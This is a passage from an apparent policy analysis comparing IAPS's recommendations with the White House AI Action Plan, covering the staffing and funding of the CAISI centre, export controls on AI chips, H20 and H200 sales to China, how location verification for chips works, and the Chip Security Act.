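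Both use the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA web page that has since been updated, attributes the agency's change of vocabulary to an executive order of September 29, 2026.

The centre has had trouble keeping staff. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of getting it, ABC News reported, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was acting director in November, and other staff had left too. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and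 money.

CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. IAPS had argued for an agency with specialised expertise rather than a large staff. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies including CAISI prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers, but such researchers are expensive to hire and the Plan provided no new funds.

Congress may provide more money and a firmer legal basis. The commerce secretary decided the centre's present form, and a later secretary could reverse that decision. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law, with $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet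 knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

Obernolte was also working with Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis, set safety provisions for frontier models and limit state AI laws. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session on a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, and for adding language to it on containing AI models, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

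## Export controls on AI chips

The White House shared IAPS's aim of keeping advanced AI chips from China, but it adopted few of IAPS's proposals. In the Action Plan, it recommended exploring location checks on chips and working with intelligence agencies against smuggling, both of which IAPS had asked for. It did not recommend banning sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, paying whistleblowers or making cloud companies report on their Chinese customers. The administration has since licensed the sale to China of a chip more powerful than the H20, while Congress has moved closer to IAPS's position.

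### The argument for controls

AI companies need chips to develop models and to run them for customers (known as deployment or inference). IAPS cited an estimate that companies already devote 60–80% of their computing power to deployment. It expected reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to increase the demand for computing power for deployment. A rival short of chips would then have to choose between research and deployment.

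Suppose, using invented numbers, a Chinese company needs 70,000 chips to serve its customers and 30,000 for research. If export controls limit it to 80,000, it can keep serving all its customers and cut its research by two-thirds, or protect its research and serve its customers with 50,000 chips. IAPS expected the effect on deployment to be immediate and the effect on research to come later and compound, presumably because a company that trains weaker models this year has less to build on next year.

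IAPS gave no source for the 60–80% estimate and did not say whether it covers Chinese companies. The choice may also be less stark for developers of open-weight models, since other companies can share the work of running them. In China, however, those companies would face the same shortage.

The main objection to the controls in early 2025 was the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. After more than two years of controls, it had released models that IAPS itself placed only about six months behind the leading American ones. IAPS replied that DeepSeek had benefited from the weak rules of 2022, and that the current approach had not failed. The timing is consistent with this, because the first rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified versions of its best chips until the government tightened them in October 2023. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, made a related point in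 its own filing to OSTP, quoting DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips" (IFP 2025).

IAPS's reply is hard to test, though. A supporter of controls can blame almost any Chinese advance on gaps in earlier rules. The compounding effects would take years to appear, and the government loosened the controls before that could happen.

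### The requests and the Plan

The quotations in this table come from AGORA's copy of the Plan.

| What IAPS asked for | What the White House recommended | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A joint task force on chip smuggling, led by BIS, with the intelligence director and the Justice, State and Homeland Security departments | A Commerce-led effort with intelligence officials on "global chip export control enforcement" | Partial match: fewer agencies |
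| Intelligence for BIS on smuggling networks | The same effort, including monitoring of places "where chips are being diverted" | Match |
| A feasibility study of delay-based location verification | "Explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" | Match |
| A pilot registry of chips within BIS | No mention | Absent |
| Controls on the H20 and equivalent chips | No chip named | Absent |
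| A review of controls on consumer graphics chips | No mention | Absent |
| A BIS whistleblower programme, funded by penalties on violators | No mention | Absent |
| A strategy for protecting overseas data centres from foreign hackers | Export deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" | Partial match: only for deals under a new export programme |
| Clear criteria for reaching the top tier of the AI diffusion rule | No mention | Absent |
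| Reports by cloud providers on their sales to Chinese entities | No mention | Absent |

IAPS had asked only for a study of location verification, so the Plan's recommendation to "explore" it counts as a match, even though "explore" is one of the weakest verbs in the Plan.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the US limits of the time, mattered most to IAPS's argument. It is worse than Nvidia's H100 for training models but, according to IFP, about 20% faster at running them, because it can move 4 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory. The best Chinese chip could move 1.6 terabytes a second. If a company uses most of its computing power to run models, a supply of H20s relieves much of the shortage that the controls are meant to create.

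The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and adversaries could buy none. IAPS wanted to let a middle-tier country move up if, for example, it enforced export controls better. But the rule provoked a backlash from allies, according to CNAS (2025), a security think tank, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In the Plan, the White House still wanted other countries to adopt American controls, but it proposed to use tariffs against those that sold China what the US withheld, rather than reward cooperation with easier access to chips as IAPS had proposed.

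Location checks cannot make up for the missing request on cloud providers. *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* points out that a Chinese company can legally rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving them.

The White House went further than IAPS on chipmaking equipment by recommending new controls on the machines' sub-systems. Existing controls mainly covered complete machines.

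### How a location check works

IAPS had set out the idea in April 2024 in a report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The scheme needs a network of "landmarks", which are servers in known places, and a secret key stored in each chip. In a typical version, a check would go like this:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
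3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, to confirm that the reply came from the right chip.
4. The landmark halves the time to get the length of a one-way trip, then multiplies it by the speed of signals in fibre-optic cable, about 200,000 km per second.
5. The result is the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark. If no restricted country lies within that distance, the chip passes.

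If a chip returns a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have taken at most 5 milliseconds each way. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip must be within about 1,000 km.

IAPS used real network measurements to show how signal delay might be used to check a chip's location in Japan. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, so a chip there must be within 933 km of Osaka and, in practice, outside China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds to reach Osaka, which only places the chip within 4,848 km. That range includes much of China, so the chip would fail the check and regulators could investigate.

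The method can show that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it is far away, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes a signal about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. An honest owner with a poor connection could therefore fail the test. To reduce false alarms, an unsigned design note that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking the fastest of about 20 readings and repeating the test over hours or days before anyone acts on the result.

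Smugglers could also use a private fibre line, which avoids the usual congestion and could fool systems that allow for normal delays. Signals on such a line cannot exceed the limit of 200,000 km per second, but a radio or laser link might. Regulators could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed. The same 10-millisecond reply would then only place the chip within 1,500 km, and IAPS thought perhaps more than half of legitimate chips might fail the location check.

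A simpler attack is to extract the chip's key and have a computer in a permitted country use it to answer instead. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to do this. They propose identifying each chip by small quirks of its hardware, and their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

Even so, IAPS considered the scheme worth trying. GPS is much more precise, but researchers have built a device for about $200 that can fake its signals, and the signals often cannot get into data centres. IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It compared the scheme to a spam filter, which is useful even though a determined sender can get past it. IAPS asked for both the scheme and a registry showing where each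 chip should be, because the registry would make cheating harder.

### Testing IAPS's influence

Location verification is the best candidate for a case of IAPS influencing the Plan, since IAPS had worked on it for more than a year. The idea developed in this order:

- January 2024: CNAS published a report on security features for AI chips, by Aarne and two co-authors, which discussed location verification.
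- April 2024: IAPS published Brass and Aarne's report.
- December 2024: CNAS returned to the subject in a guide to securing the chip supply chain.
- March 14, 2025: IAPS asked OSTP for a feasibility study and a registry. Brass and Aarne both contributed to the filing.
- March 15, 2025: IFP asked for lower limits on exports to smuggling hotspots, with exceptions for chips that have features such as geolocation.
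- May 2025: Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require security mechanisms on advanced chips, which might include regular location checks through a server, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House version followed on May 15.
- July 23, 2025: The White House published the Plan. At about the same time, a House committee was considering replacing continuous location checks in the bill with periodic ones, as Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported.

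The evidence that the filing influenced the Plan is not strong. At least one other respondent had asked for something similar, and the Plan's drafters could have taken the phrase "location verification" from a bill already before Congress. The Plan also omits the more distinctive parts of the request, the delay-based method and the registry.

IAPS more likely influenced the wider debate. Its 2024 report discussed the idea early and in unusual detail, and people working on chip security used it. The report may have reached the White House through Congress or other think tanks, but none of the documents in the sequence proves this. If it did, it probably mattered more than the single line in the filing.

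In its filing, IFP asked for controls on the H20 and for a fund that would use money from penalties to reward people who report smuggling, which also weakens any claim IAPS might make to have influenced policy on either.

### IAPS's reaction to the Plan

IAPS welcomed the Plan, writing in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* that it "incorporates several priorities" from the institute's filing and other research. IAPS listed export controls and location verification first. The texts do overlap, but that alone does not show that IAPS influenced the Plan. Another respondent, the Institute for Security and Technology, was similarly "heartened" to find many of its issues reflected in the administration's executive orders on AI (IST 2025).

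One item on IAPS's list was the need for secure data centres for defence and intelligence work, which IAPS said it had "talked a lot about privately". If those conversations included officials, they may have mattered more than anything in the filing, but a comparison of public documents would not capture them.

IAPS also published comments from individual researchers. Aarne wrote that the institute had "championed" location verification and that he and Brass had written "the first full report" on it. He acknowledged that the Plan only called for exploring it, but thought this could include trials with Nvidia in high-risk countries. He added that Congress would have to give BIS more money to act on what it learned.

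Other researchers were more critical. Jenny Marron noted that the executive orders released with the Plan promoted AI but left out the Plan's security measures. Christopher Covino again proposed REACT, a rapid-response council that the Plan did not include. Oscar Delaney wanted more transparency from American developers. Peter Wildeford cited a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had taken more than $1 billion of AI chips into China while the government was writing the Plan.

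### Sales to China

US policy on the H20 briefly matched what IAPS wanted. The administration halted exports of the chip in April 2025, a month after the filing, but reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It then allowed Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025).

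The administration argued that it was better for Chinese companies to build their AI on American technology. On this view, a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. IFP, which wanted to ban the H20, agreed in part, acknowledging that broad bans can weaken American companies and encourage foreign buyers to redesign their products to avoid American parts.

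Aarne rejected the argument for sales. He expected American chips to help Chinese AI companies win customers around the world "without doing much to slow down Huawei and SMIC", China's leading chip designer and its leading chip manufacturer. He also pointed out that the Plan mostly discusses allies' use of American technology and calls for denying advanced chips to adversaries. The two sides disagree mainly about whether Chinese companies would come to rely on American chips or use them only until Chinese ones were good enough.

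Later sales policy went further against IAPS's advice. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences to send 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Nvidia received approval for almost 580,000 of the chips, again in exchange for part of the revenue, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). IAPS had wanted a "revitalized" BIS to lead the fight against smuggling. The head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals for the H200, a more powerful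 chip than the H20, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Too few of the approved chips have been delivered to properly test either side's prediction. The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described July deliveries as negligible and said officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in one quarter before it stopped shipping them, as Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

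### Location checks and whistleblowers in Congress

BIS does not appear to have issued a rule on location checks, but Congress may require one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

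The committee's version is looser than a requirement for location checks. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, but the department could choose periodic inspections instead of signals from the chip (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Rehman objects that a company that knew about an inspection could move smuggled chips beforehand.

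The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

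The other main dispute is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features would give attackers a new way into chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that it does not require a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation. The bill therefore does not go as far as some of the uses discussed in IAPS's 2024 report, such as disabling chips that failed a check.

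By July 2026, senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the final text.

The whistleblower programme, which is not in the Plan, has also advanced. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, under which BIS would reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The House must also pass the bill before it can become law.
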